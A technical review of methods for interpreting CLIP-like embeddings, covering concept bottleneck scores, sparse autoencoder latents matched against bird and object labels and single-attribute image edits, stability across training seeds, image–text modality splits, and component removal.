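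## Annotated images and single-attribute edits

Measuring how often a component misses its concept, or is active without it, requires images for which someone has recorded which concepts are present.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) used such a collection, Broden, to count the concepts encoded in single directions of CLIP's embedding space. Broden has 63,305 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, colours and textures. The directions came from a singular value decomposition of the text embeddings of the ImageNet class names, so nobody had chosen them to match concepts. For each concept, the researchers took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them by value along a direction. They counted the concept as encoded in that direction if nearly all the images with the concept came first (an average precision of at least 0.9).

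The average number of concepts encoded by a direction ranged from 3 to 16 across models. It was above 10 for most CLIP models, which Crabbé and colleagues call highly polysemantic. However, the count includes related concepts. For example, in two of OpenAI's models, the most important direction best detected "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated", which all describe surfaces with a regular pattern of spots or holes.

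Using equal numbers of images with and without the concept also makes the test lenient. Suppose a direction has a high value for 90% of the images with a concept and 10% of those without it. In a balanced set, 90% of the images with high values show the concept. If only one image in 100 shows the concept, that share falls to about 8%.

### High scores for parts that are not visible

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the name of a concept instead. A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier that first scores an image on a list of human-readable concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Many such models use the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the concept's name as the score, which avoids having to label images with concepts.

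To test these scores, they chose pairs of classes and, for each pair, a part typical of the first class and absent from the second. They compared images of the first class with the part visible, images of the first class without it visible, and images of the second class. The table gives the average scores, which are evidently cosines multiplied by 100. The last column shows how often images of the first class scored higher without the part visible than with it.

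| Images | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The score depends far more on the class than on whether the part is visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this "concept hallucination". They note that the images without the part include many more close-ups, which may raise those images' scores and make CLIP look somewhat worse than it is.

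They also tried to remove the influence of context by splitting the score into contributions from attention heads and image regions, then giving more weight to heads whose strongest regions overlapped with outlines of the concept. They measured the probability that a random image with the part scores higher than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The correction raised this probability from 0.55 to 0.59 on MonumAI, from 0.50 to 0.60 on ImageNet and from 0.49 to 0.53 on CUB, so even the corrected score detects parts poorly.

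Using the corrected score lowered the bottleneck models' accuracy at predicting the class by less than one percentage point. Neither score reliably detects parts, so a bottleneck model's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts are correct.

These results concern directions given by text embeddings. The image embedding could still contain information about a visible beak in a direction that doesn't match the word "beak", as it does for the pairing of colours with shapes. Autoencoders learn their directions from images, so they might find one. Testing this requires labels for individual images, because if every bird of a species were labelled as having a visible beak, a latent that responds to the species would look like a perfect beak detector.

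### Matching latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues compared autoencoder latents with labels for individual images. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on CLIP embeddings of images from CUB, which has labels for 312 bird attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and MSCOCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders, mostly with 32 active latents per image, and repeated the experiments with DINOv2 embeddings.

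A label is either present or absent, so they reduce each latent to the same form, counting it as on if its activation is above zero. *Precision* (P) is the share of the images where the latent is on that show the attribute. *Recall* (R) is the share of the images with the attribute where the latent is on. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The simplest version of the test matches each attribute with the one latent that has the highest F1 for it. This lowers the score of an attribute that feature splitting has divided among several latents. Suppose a collection has 20 striped birds, and three latents, A, B and C, each respond to some of them. A also responds to every striped bird that C responds to.

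| Latents | Striped birds found | Other birds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 6, none found by A | 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| A or C | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A or B | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Picking the two best individual latents would give A and C, which together are no better than A alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore choose latents one at a time with a greedy method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. After choosing A, the method removes the 12 birds that A detects and selects the latent that best matches the remaining eight. This is B, which detects six of them, while C detects none. The method stops when adding another latent would not improve the group's F1, or when the group reaches a maximum size, usually three.

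A poor first latent can prevent a good match. Suppose a fourth latent, D, is on for all 20 striped birds and 13 others. Its F1 is 0.755, slightly higher than A's, so choosing by F1 would select D. No striped birds would be left to cover, and the group would stay at 0.755. Klotz and colleagues avoid this by choosing latents with F0.5, a related score that gives more weight to precision. It is 0.88 for A and 0.66 for D, so the method chooses A and then reaches 0.90 by adding B.

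A group counts as on if any of its latents is on. This works when latents divide an attribute into kinds, such as striped sparrows and striped wrens, but not when an attribute requires two latents at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" split between a latent for stripes and one for bellies. A group of these two would be on for every bird with a visible belly, so the method would miss the striped belly attribute.

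### Correcting for chance

The best match also improves with the number of latents, even if none of them tracks a concept. Suppose 20 of 100 images show an attribute and each latent is on for 20 images chosen at random. An average latent would be on for four of the 20 images with the attribute and have an F1 of 0.20. The best of 128 latents would typically have an F1 of about 0.40, and the best of 4,096 about 0.50.

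Klotz and colleagues correct for this by running the same matching on an untrained autoencoder of the same size and subtracting its score. The untrained autoencoder has random weights, but it still receives real CLIP embeddings, so similar images tend to activate the same latents. The subtraction therefore removes chance matches and some of the structure that comes from CLIP's embeddings rather than from training the autoencoder.

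### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of edited image pairs to check that the matched latents respond to the attribute itself and not to something that usually occurs with it.

For *synCUB*, the image-editing model FLUX.2 received a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. It was prompted to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. For *synCOCO*, FLUX.2 was used to remove every instance of one kind of object from a scene. No objects were added, because adding a car to a kitchen, for example, would make the picture unrealistic.

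They trained classifiers on the original photographs and flagged any pair in which the classifier's output didn't fit the intended change. Four of the authors then checked images by eye:

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share flagged | 54% | 72% |
| Reviewed by eye | flagged pairs | every pair kept |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

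The reviewers rejected 36% of the 2,504 synCOCO pairs that passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They did not initially review the synCUB pairs that passed, but they rejected 10.7% of 150 such pairs in a later blind check. They also rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, although the original review had removed only about 8% of them. More than a tenth of the synCUB pairs may therefore be faulty, which would tend to lower the scores of good latents.

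The *Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score* (TAPAScore) measures how the matched groups respond. For each pair, a group scores +1 if the edit turns it on, −1 if the edit turns it off and 0 if it stays the same. With Δ_add as the average for the groups matched to the added attributes, and Δ_rem as the average for those matched to the removed ones,

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

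Suppose 100 edits change a bird's breast from solid to striped. The "striped" group turns on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The "solid" group turns off in 30 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. Perfect detectors would score 2. The maximum on synCOCO is 1, because its edits add nothing, so Δ_add is set to zero.

The score depends only on whether a group is on or off. If removing a dog lowers a dog latent's activation from 5 to 0.1, the latent is still on and scores 0. Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that uses the size of the activations, and it had a lower TAPAScore in nearly every setting. This comparison favours their own method, which ignores the size of the activations, as the TAPAScore does.

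### Better matches, weaker responses

For every type of autoencoder, groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the CUB attributes needed no more than five. They suggest that the autoencoder hasn't properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

Even with groups of up to three latents per attribute, all the autoencoders scored well below the linear probes, so the groups miss much of the information in the embeddings.

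The effect of dictionary size depended on the type of autoencoder and on the images. The table gives the CLIP results, with the label scores corrected for chance.

| Autoencoder | Match with CUB labels | Response to CUB edits | Response to MSCOCO edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | best at 512 latents | similar pattern to the match | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | best at 256 | similar pattern to the match | best at 2,048, but low overall |
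| TopK | best at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | best at 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

On MSCOCO, the match with the labels rose with dictionary size for all four types and then levelled off. A large dictionary can therefore match labels better than a small one while responding less to edits. Across all autoencoders trained on CUB, those with better matches tended to respond better to edits. On MSCOCO, the correlation between label match and response to edits was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents.

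Klotz and colleagues conclude that larger TopK dictionaries match labels without encoding the attributes in a causally valid way, but they don't test what the latents encode instead. The latents may encode species. If a large dictionary has separate latents for three species with striped breasts, those latents together will match the label "striped breast" well. Editing the breast leaves the rest of the bird unchanged, so the species latents could stay active. This would fit Kazmierczak and colleagues' finding that CLIP's scores for parts mostly follow the class.

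An example from MSCOCO suggests the same. The four images that most strongly activate the latent matched to "sports ball" all show tennis, but no ball is visible in one of them. If this latent responds to tennis in general, it would stay active after the ball is removed from a picture of a tennis court.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether edits affect the groups for attributes that should stay the same. On average, 12% of these groups turned on or off on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They describe these rates as low, but CUB has about 300 attributes besides the edited ones, so a rate of 21% would mean that one edit changes about 60 groups. Some changes are expected because attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow crown" overlap, and one latent can belong to several groups.

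Other changes may come from the editing model, which can leave traces throughout an image. The classifiers used for filtering had a lower average F1 on the edited images than on the originals (0.37 versus 0.62 for MSCOCO, and 0.28 versus 0.42 for CUB), which Klotz and colleagues attribute to a difference between synthetic and real images. A useful control would have the editing model redraw each image without changing any attribute, then count how many groups turn on or off. If editing generally turned latents off, it would raise the synCOCO score, which rewards only groups that turn off. However, an untrained TopK autoencoder scored near zero, so the effect is probably small for TopK autoencoders.

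Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to autoencoders trained on more images. CUB is a small collection, and on its test images the reconstruction error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders rose as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. The drop in response for large dictionaries was also smaller with DINOv2. The results don't show how a dictionary of 12,288 latents trained on all of ImageNet would perform.

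### Mistakes and gaps in the labels

A poor match can result from problems with the labels. Three of the four images that most strongly activated the group matched to "orange upperparts" were labelled as lacking the attribute, but the birds in them have orange underparts. The latents seem to detect orange plumage regardless of its position, so "orange upperparts" is too narrow a name. For "striped breast", one of the top images shows a striped bird that the annotators had mislabelled, so a correct response was counted as an error.

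None of the top four images for "purple underparts" had the attribute. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the attribute is too rare in CUB for the autoencoder to learn a latent for it.

A latent may also respond to a single concept that the labels don't include. *SPARC* (2025), which describes latents by the labels of the images that activate them, warns that monosemantic latents may not align with a dataset's labels. MSCOCO has no label for tennis, so even a perfect tennis detector could match only a labeled object such as "tennis racket" or "sports ball". Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the latents without a match represent backgrounds or simple visual features. A low score on these tests is therefore weaker evidence that a latent doesn't track a single concept than a failure to respond to an edit is that the latent's name is wrong.

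### Scores that untrained autoencoders can pass

Klotz and colleagues also used their untrained autoencoder to check the measures themselves. A measure of interpretability should be clearly higher for a trained autoencoder than for one with random weights, or for random activations. They compared their own measures with three others:

| Measure | What it is based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score | similarity of the images that activate a latent | hardly changes |
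| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | how well a trained predictor links latents to attributes | hardly changes on CUB, falls on MSCOCO |
| CKNNA | whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | higher for the untrained autoencoder |
| Match with labels | F1 of latents or groups | falls clearly |
| TAPAScore | response to edits | falls to near zero |

The CKNNA result is not surprising, because random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. An untrained autoencoder can therefore keep similar images close together even though none of its latents has been trained to represent anything. Measures of this kind show how well the latents as a whole preserve the embedding space, but give little information about individual latents.

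Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over all the latents in a dictionary, a use they acknowledge it wasn't designed for. Their check shows that a dictionary's average score is poor evidence that training has produced interpretable latents. It doesn't show that a latent with a score of 0.9 is meaningless, because the average can stay the same while a few hundred latents become much more coherent.

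A similar problem arises when researchers compare whole dictionaries with sets of human-defined concepts. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) trained concept bottleneck models on labelled concepts, which gives one direction per concept. They tested whether a few autoencoder atoms, mixed with non-negative weights, can rebuild each direction. The mixtures form a cone, as in SLiCC. *Coverage* is the share of the concept directions' total squared length that the mixtures recover.

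Coverage of a concept can be high even when no single atom matches it. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and the dictionary has the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding 0.625 of each gives (1, 0), so coverage is 1, but each atom has a cosine of only 0.8 with "dog".

Rocchi and colleagues therefore also report R² and an average correlation. R² measures how well all the latents together predict the bottleneck model's concept scores. The average correlation measures how closely individual latents resemble their best-matching concepts, both in direction and in the images that activate them. The table gives results for trained TopK autoencoders first, then untrained ones.

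| Network and images | Coverage | R² | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.16 |

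Coverage is always higher for the untrained autoencoder. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions are more widely spread than learned ones, so their mixtures can reach more of the space. They conclude that coverage is useful only when combined with the other measures.

The trained autoencoders have higher R², but on CUB the untrained ones come close. A regression on thousands of latents can fit a small set of images well even if the latents have no particular meaning. The average correlations are low throughout, partly because they include every latent in the dictionary, and many latents may represent things that are not on the list of concepts. The averages don't show how well the best latent for a given concept matches it.

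None of the three networks is a CLIP model, so the figures don't apply to CLIP, although coverage is probably a weak measure there too. The human-defined directions are also an imperfect standard, because Rocchi and colleagues gave every image in a class the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A bird photographed from behind would still be labelled as having a striped breast if most birds of its species have one. A direction learned from such labels could represent the species instead of the stripes, and a latent for that species would then count as a good match.

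## Repeatability across training runs, and agreement between images and text

The tests with labels and edits examine one trained dictionary at a time. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the *seed*, and training again with another seed can produce different latents. CLIP doesn't change between runs, so a latent that appears with only one seed may not reflect any structure in CLIP's embeddings.

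Captions allow a similar check, because a component that stands for dogs should be active for both photographs of dogs and captions about them.

### Matching the components of two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers first pair the directions of the two runs. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the pairing with the highest total similarity exactly. With d_i for the directions of one run, d′_i for those of the other and π for a pairing, the stability of n latents is

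$$\text{Stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Suppose each run has two latents, with these cosines between them:

| | Run 2, latent A | Run 2, latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, dog | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Run 1, snow | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Matching the most similar pair first would put dog with A and leave snow with B, for an average of 0.5. The best pairing is dog with B and snow with A, which averages 0.8.

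An average cosine similarity of 0.5 can mean that half of the directions recur exactly while the rest are perpendicular to their partners, or that every direction is 60 degrees away from its partner. Chance also raises the average, because each direction has thousands of possible partners. Two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. But pairing can understate agreement. If one run learns a latent for dogs and the other learns separate latents for terriers and hounds, only one of those two can be the dog latent's partner.

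### Common components recur, rare ones mostly don't

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five BatchTopK autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the seed. They compared every pair of runs, first using all latents and then using only the 512 with the highest average activation in each run.

| Latents | Share of total activation | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 100% | 0.16 |
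| 512 most active | about 99% | 0.92 |
| Other 3,584 | about 1% | at most about 0.05 |

The last stability figure follows from the other two. It is lower than the figure that random directions of length one would give in 768 dimensions, possibly because training limits directions to length one but allows shorter ones, and a short direction has a small dot product with any partner. The low score may therefore reflect short directions as well as different ones.

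A stability of 0.92 is good evidence that the common latents don't depend on the seed. But seven out of eight latents are outside this group, including coherent ones such as the latent for yaks. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that training doesn't recover these consistently because they contribute so little to the reconstruction, and advise caution in using them. A common latent can also recur without representing a visual concept. Many of the most active latents have directions that separate images from text almost perfectly, and a latent that was active for every image would recur in every run without describing what any image shows.

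In a second experiment, they trained autoencoders on seven mixtures of images and captions, from five images per caption to five captions per image. When the training data contained more text, more of the less active latents were text latents. The most active latents stayed in similar places on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, but such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than a stability score. The experiment also varied only the proportion of images to captions. A collection in which dogs often appear without leashes would be a better test of whether a component blends dogs with leashes.

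### Tying components to the data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for several vision models four times each, with different seeds, and found that the results were unstable. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, stability was about 0.5, even with more than 250 million training vectors. Changing 5 or 10% of the data had a similar effect to changing the seed. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the data less accurately.

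An ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere in the space. Fel and colleagues require each atom to be a weighted average of real data points:

$$D=WA,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1$$

The rows of A are the data points, the rows of D are the atoms, and W holds the weights. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the data. A relaxed version of the method lets the atoms move slightly outside the hull. Fel and colleagues report that their method is about as stable as the older ones and that the relaxed version reconstructs as well as the best existing autoencoders.

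Under the constraint, W needs a weight for every combination of atom and data point. With 4,096 atoms and 600,000 embeddings, that would be about 2.5 billion weights, so large datasets require a smaller set of points to average. The hull may also exclude the direction of a concept that never occurs alone. Suppose a plain animal has the embedding (1, 0) and a striped one has (1, 1). Every average of the two has a first entry of 1, so no atom can have the stripes direction (0, 1). The closest available atom is the striped animal's embedding, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the stripes direction. Subtracting the average embedding first would remove the problem in this example, so the severity of the problem depends on how researchers prepare the data.

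The constraint also makes high stability less informative, because the tighter the limits on the atoms, the more of the agreement between runs comes from those limits. SpLiCE is the extreme case, since its atoms are fixed. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the atoms recover known classification directions and separate artificial mixtures of images. They report that the relaxed version did better than ordinary autoencoders, which is more direct evidence than stability that its atoms are meaningful.

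### Whether different dictionaries can all be right

Dictionaries that differ between training runs could each be a correct but incomplete description of the same space. If CLIP's embeddings contain more rare concepts than an autoencoder has latents, one run may learn a latent for yaks and another a latent for llamas. The coherent rare latents fit this explanation.

Two dictionaries that both reconstruct embeddings accurately may not be equally valid, as an experiment with artificial data shows. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) created embeddings that have cosines similar to CLIP's and that two dictionaries describe exactly. One dictionary has a single atom for each concept that images and text share, while the other has separate image and text atoms for each of these concepts. In the main experiment, the separate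 atoms for a concept had a cosine of 0.999, so the researchers treated the single atom as the true one.

They trained an ordinary autoencoder and one with an extra penalty favouring latents that respond to both images and text. Both reconstructed the embeddings with an R² of at least 0.99. But the ordinary autoencoder learned false single-modality latents, and when its latents were matched to the true concepts, their activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29. The penalty raised this to 0.52. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly and still differ in how well they recover the underlying concepts.

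For real embeddings, labels and edits could help researchers choose between dictionaries. If two runs disagree about stripes, researchers could edit the stripes on a bird's breast in an image and check whether each run's relevant latents respond only to that change. If both sets do, the dictionaries may be dividing up the same concept in different ways. If only one does, its dictionary describes stripes better.

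### Components for pictures and components for captions

The ordinary autoencoder in this experiment split shared concepts by modality, and Papadimitriou and colleagues found a similar split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They measured it with a *modality score*:

$$\text{modality score}_k=\frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images}+\text{average activation on text}}$$

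A latent with an average activation of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.75. Most latents scored close to 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the researchers weighted each latent by its average activation, almost all the weight was near 0 or 1. By this measure, a typical "dog" latent responds to pictures of dogs or to captions about them, but not both.

The directions are less divided by modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier to tell images from text, and many were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. They attribute the difference to the activation rule. Suppose that dog photographs have a value of 0.5 along a direction, dog captions have 0.3, and everything else has 0. With a threshold of 0.4, the latent is active only for dog photographs. But if dogs appear in 5% of the images and 5% of the captions, the direction separates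 images from text with only 52.5% accuracy. A latent can therefore respond to a single modality even though its direction barely separates images from text overall.

To find latents that belong together, they defined a *bridge score* for an image latent i and a text latent j:

$$B_{ij}=\text{average of }(a_i^{\text{image}}\,a_j^{\text{text}})\times\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

The average is over matching image-caption pairs. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs concern dogs, and the image latent has an activation of 2 on these images, the text latent has an activation of 1 on their captions, and both are inactive on the other pairs. The average product is 0.2, and if the cosine between the latents' directions is 0.5, the bridge score is 0.1. In one of the paper's examples, a visual latent for surfboards has high bridge scores with a group of related text latents.

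This shows how separate latents can jointly represent a concept, but it doesn't show that the two latents in each pair have the same meaning. Latents for dogs and leashes, for example, are often active together. The score also rises when latents are more strongly or more frequently active. Dividing the product by the average activation of each latent would show which pairs occur together more often than expected.

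### Training for equal energy

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from what they call the *Iso-Energy Assumption*. They define the energy of a latent as its average squared activation and assume that a shared concept has the same energy in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[a_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[a_k^2]$$

This condition alone is weak, because a latent that responded to photographs of dogs and to captions about taxes could meet it. The training penalty is stricter because it favors a high cosine similarity between the sparse codes of an image and its own caption, which requires the same latents to be active in both.

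The encoder uses *matching pursuit*, which selects the atom that best matches the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. The penalty has a weight of about 0.0001. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that it had almost no effect below this value, and that above 0.001 some latents became active for every input. These latents make the codes of images and captions more similar but don't represent any concept.

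They also created artificial data in which the image and text versions of each concept had different directions. The penalty made little difference there. The average match was 0.83 without it and 0.81 with it. This suggests that a small penalty doesn't create false shared concepts, at least in data of this kind.

For real models, they trained both versions on a million embeddings from LAION, with 20 active atoms per embedding. The table gives the results without and with the penalty. The third column divides the image–text alignment due to shared atoms by the alignment due to single-modality atoms. The last column gives the change in retrieval recall (the share of searches that find the right match) when the single-modality atoms are removed.

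| Model | R² | Shared ÷ single-modality alignment | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 / 0.837 | 0.33 / 4.23 | 0.224 / 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 / 0.787 | 1.57 / 4.09 | 0.039 / 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.754 / 0.742 | 4.07 / 16.02 | 0.037 / 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.755 / 0.747 | 8.74 / 16.58 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 / 0.784 | 1.37 / 2.18 | 0.023 / 0.006 |
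| SigLIP 2 | 0.884 / 0.885 | 0.71 / 1.48 | 0.007 / −0.006 |

The penalty hardly changes the reconstruction, but it moves alignment to the shared atoms in every model. These atoms represent colours, objects and actions in both pictures and text. Single-modality atoms often represent features such as badly cropped images or patterns of names in captions. A few very active ones work like a constant offset for all images or all texts.

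Dhimoïla and colleagues' conclusion that shared atoms carry the entire alignment signal is too strong. For SigLIP 2, a ratio of 1.48 would mean that single-modality atoms carry about 40% of the alignment. For CLIP ViT-B/32, removing those atoms still changes recall by 0.125. The conclusion fits the two OpenCLIP models best.

### Removing the single-modality atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues then rebuilt the embeddings from the shared atoms alone. This nearly closed the modality gap, so that captions were about as close to their nearest images as other images were. An earlier method shifts the embeddings so that the image and text averages coincide, but it leaves the two groups with different shapes. In one comparison, shifting the averages lowered recall from about 0.9 to 0.80, while removing the single-modality atoms left it at about 0.9.

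The gap closes partly by definition, because the removed atoms are exactly those whose activity differs most between images and text. The more informative result is that retrieval still works. Dhimoïla and colleagues explain this with a theorem about perpendicular parts. Let an image embedding be s + v and a text embedding be s′ + t, where s and s′ hold shared content, v is specific to images and t is specific to text. If v, t and the shared part are all perpendicular to one another, then

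$$(s+v)\cdot(s'+t)=s\cdot s'$$

Removing v and t therefore leaves the dot product unchanged.

Dhimoïla and colleagues name as a limitation that the experiments use reconstructed embeddings. The reconstructions have an R² between 0.74 and 0.89, so they miss 11 to 26% of the variance before any atoms are removed. The missing part could contain more of the gap, or more shared content, than the dictionary shows.

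### Activity in both modalities and agreement in meaning

A latent that is active for both images and text may still respond to a different concept in each. Liao, Yang and Wei checked for this with an automated procedure in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026). They studied Qwen2.5-VL, which generates text from images and text, so their results don't apply directly to CLIP's embeddings.

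Their method groups neighbouring image patches into regions when the model treats them as related. It trains with two penalties, neither of which uses the text. One encourages each latent to specialise in one region, and the other encourages the patches of a region to share a small set of latents.

For the check, a vision-language model describes the image regions that activate a latent. A second language model separately summarises these descriptions and the text that activates the latent, then decides whether the two summaries agree. The table gives percentages of the latents that had a usable summary, first for an ordinary TopK autoencoder and then for the structured one. The last column is the product of the other two.

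| Layer | Respond to both | Of these, consistent | Respond to both and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 / 72.1 | 29.4 / 33.7 | 22.7 / 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 / 48.2 | 32.7 / 36.6 | 25.2 / 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 / 40.4 | 32.2 / 34.8 | 21.9 / 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 / 54.9 | 30.8 / 31.9 | 20.2 / 17.5 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that consistency improves at every layer. But fewer latents respond to both images and text, so consistent shared latents become rarer at three of the four layers. The structured autoencoder may mostly turn inconsistent shared latents into visual ones. That could make each latent easier to interpret, but it doesn't bring images and text closer together.

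In both versions, about two thirds of the latents that respond to both images and text failed the consistency check. One structured latent responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. A modality score near 0.5 would not reveal such a mismatch.

The check depends heavily on its judges, which are Qwen models like the one under study. The model that describes the image regions also wrote the captions. When Liao and colleagues had a model summarise the images directly, without describing each one first, the share of latents with a usable summary at layer 5 fell from 98.8% to 66.4%. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean that more summaries are correct, and a comparison with human judgements would show how often the models recognise a shared concept.

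### Whether the agreement belongs to the original model

Sparse CLIP builds agreement between images and text into the model itself. Qin and colleagues applied the modality score to its coordinates and found that most respond to both images and text, even as early as 1% of the way through training. The contrastive loss helps explain why, because it discourages coordinates that are active only for images. All coordinates are non-negative, so such a coordinate adds nothing to the dot product with any caption. But it lengthens the image vector, so scaling the vector back to length one shrinks the differences between its dot products with right and wrong captions. Sparse CLIP shows that a model with shared components can perform well, but not that ordinary CLIP has the same components.

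The aligned autoencoder is more informative about the original model, because CLIP stays fixed and only the dictionary changes. The results without the penalty are the best evidence that the penalty does not simply impose the agreement. In four of the six models, shared atoms already accounted for more of the alignment than single-modality atoms did. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the result depended on the dictionary. With a BatchTopK autoencoder and no penalty, the ratio of shared to single-modality alignment was 0.97 with 4,096 atoms and 20 active, but 2.71 with 32,768 atoms and 50 active, about the same as the 2.69 that the aligned autoencoder reached at that size.

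The split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of the embeddings, and neither is the exact share of alignment that the shared atoms account for. Training an autoencoder with the penalty on images paired with shuffled captions could separate the penalty's effect from structure in CLIP. If this autoencoder found just as many shared atoms, and these aligned the true pairs just as well, the penalty would explain the agreement. If the shared atoms disappeared or no longer helped match images with their captions, the agreement would depend on a correspondence already in CLIP's embeddings.

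## Removing or amplifying a component

A component can recur in every training run and respond to both images and captions without affecting any task that uses CLIP's embeddings. To test for an effect, researchers change the amount of that component, keep the other amounts fixed, and pass the result to a classifier, a search system, an image generator or a language model. They make this change in the embedding or in one of the encoder's layers, whereas Klotz and colleagues edited the picture before CLIP processed it.

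### How an edit works

Suppose a method writes an embedding z as a sum of directions d with amounts a. Changing the amount of component j to c gives

$$z' = z + (c-a_j)\,d_j$$

Removing a component means setting c = 0, and amplifying it means setting c larger than a_j. Many studies edit the reconstructed embedding instead of z, so their results also include the reconstruction error.

The effect on zero-shot classification follows from this formula. If t_A and t_B are the text vectors of two classes, the difference between their scores changes by

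$$(c-a_j)\;d_j\cdot(t_A-t_B)$$

Removing a component therefore affects the choice between two classes only if the image's embedding contains some of it and the component's direction favours one class. Removing a component that represents snow perfectly can still have no effect on telling dogs from cats, because "dog" and "cat" match the snow direction equally well.

Removal is harder when directions are not at right angles. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "leash" be (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. One way to remove the leash is to subtract its true amount. Another is to *project out* its direction d, which means subtracting (z·d)d from the embedding z so that nothing is left along d. The last three columns give the dot product with the dog direction.

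| Photograph | Embedding | Before | True amount subtracted | Leash projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Dog on a leash | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Projecting out the leash direction removes 36% of the dog reading, even from the photograph without a leash. Deleting an autoencoder's leash latent can have the same effect. If the encoder weights equal the autoencoder's directions, the leash latent has a value of 0.6 for the dog alone, and deleting it subtracts exactly the same vector. SpLiCE's word list allows cosines of up to 0.9 between words, and at that value projecting out one word would remove 81% of the other.

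In the second row, even a perfect removal lowers the dog score from 1.60 to 1.00, because the leash had been adding to it. A fall in another concept's score therefore does not prove that the component was mixed.

Removing a component can also remove too little of the concept. In the earlier example of a dog in the snow, SpLiCE gave "snow" an amount of zero, so deleting "snow" would change nothing, and the embedding would still have a dot product of 0.6 with the snow direction.

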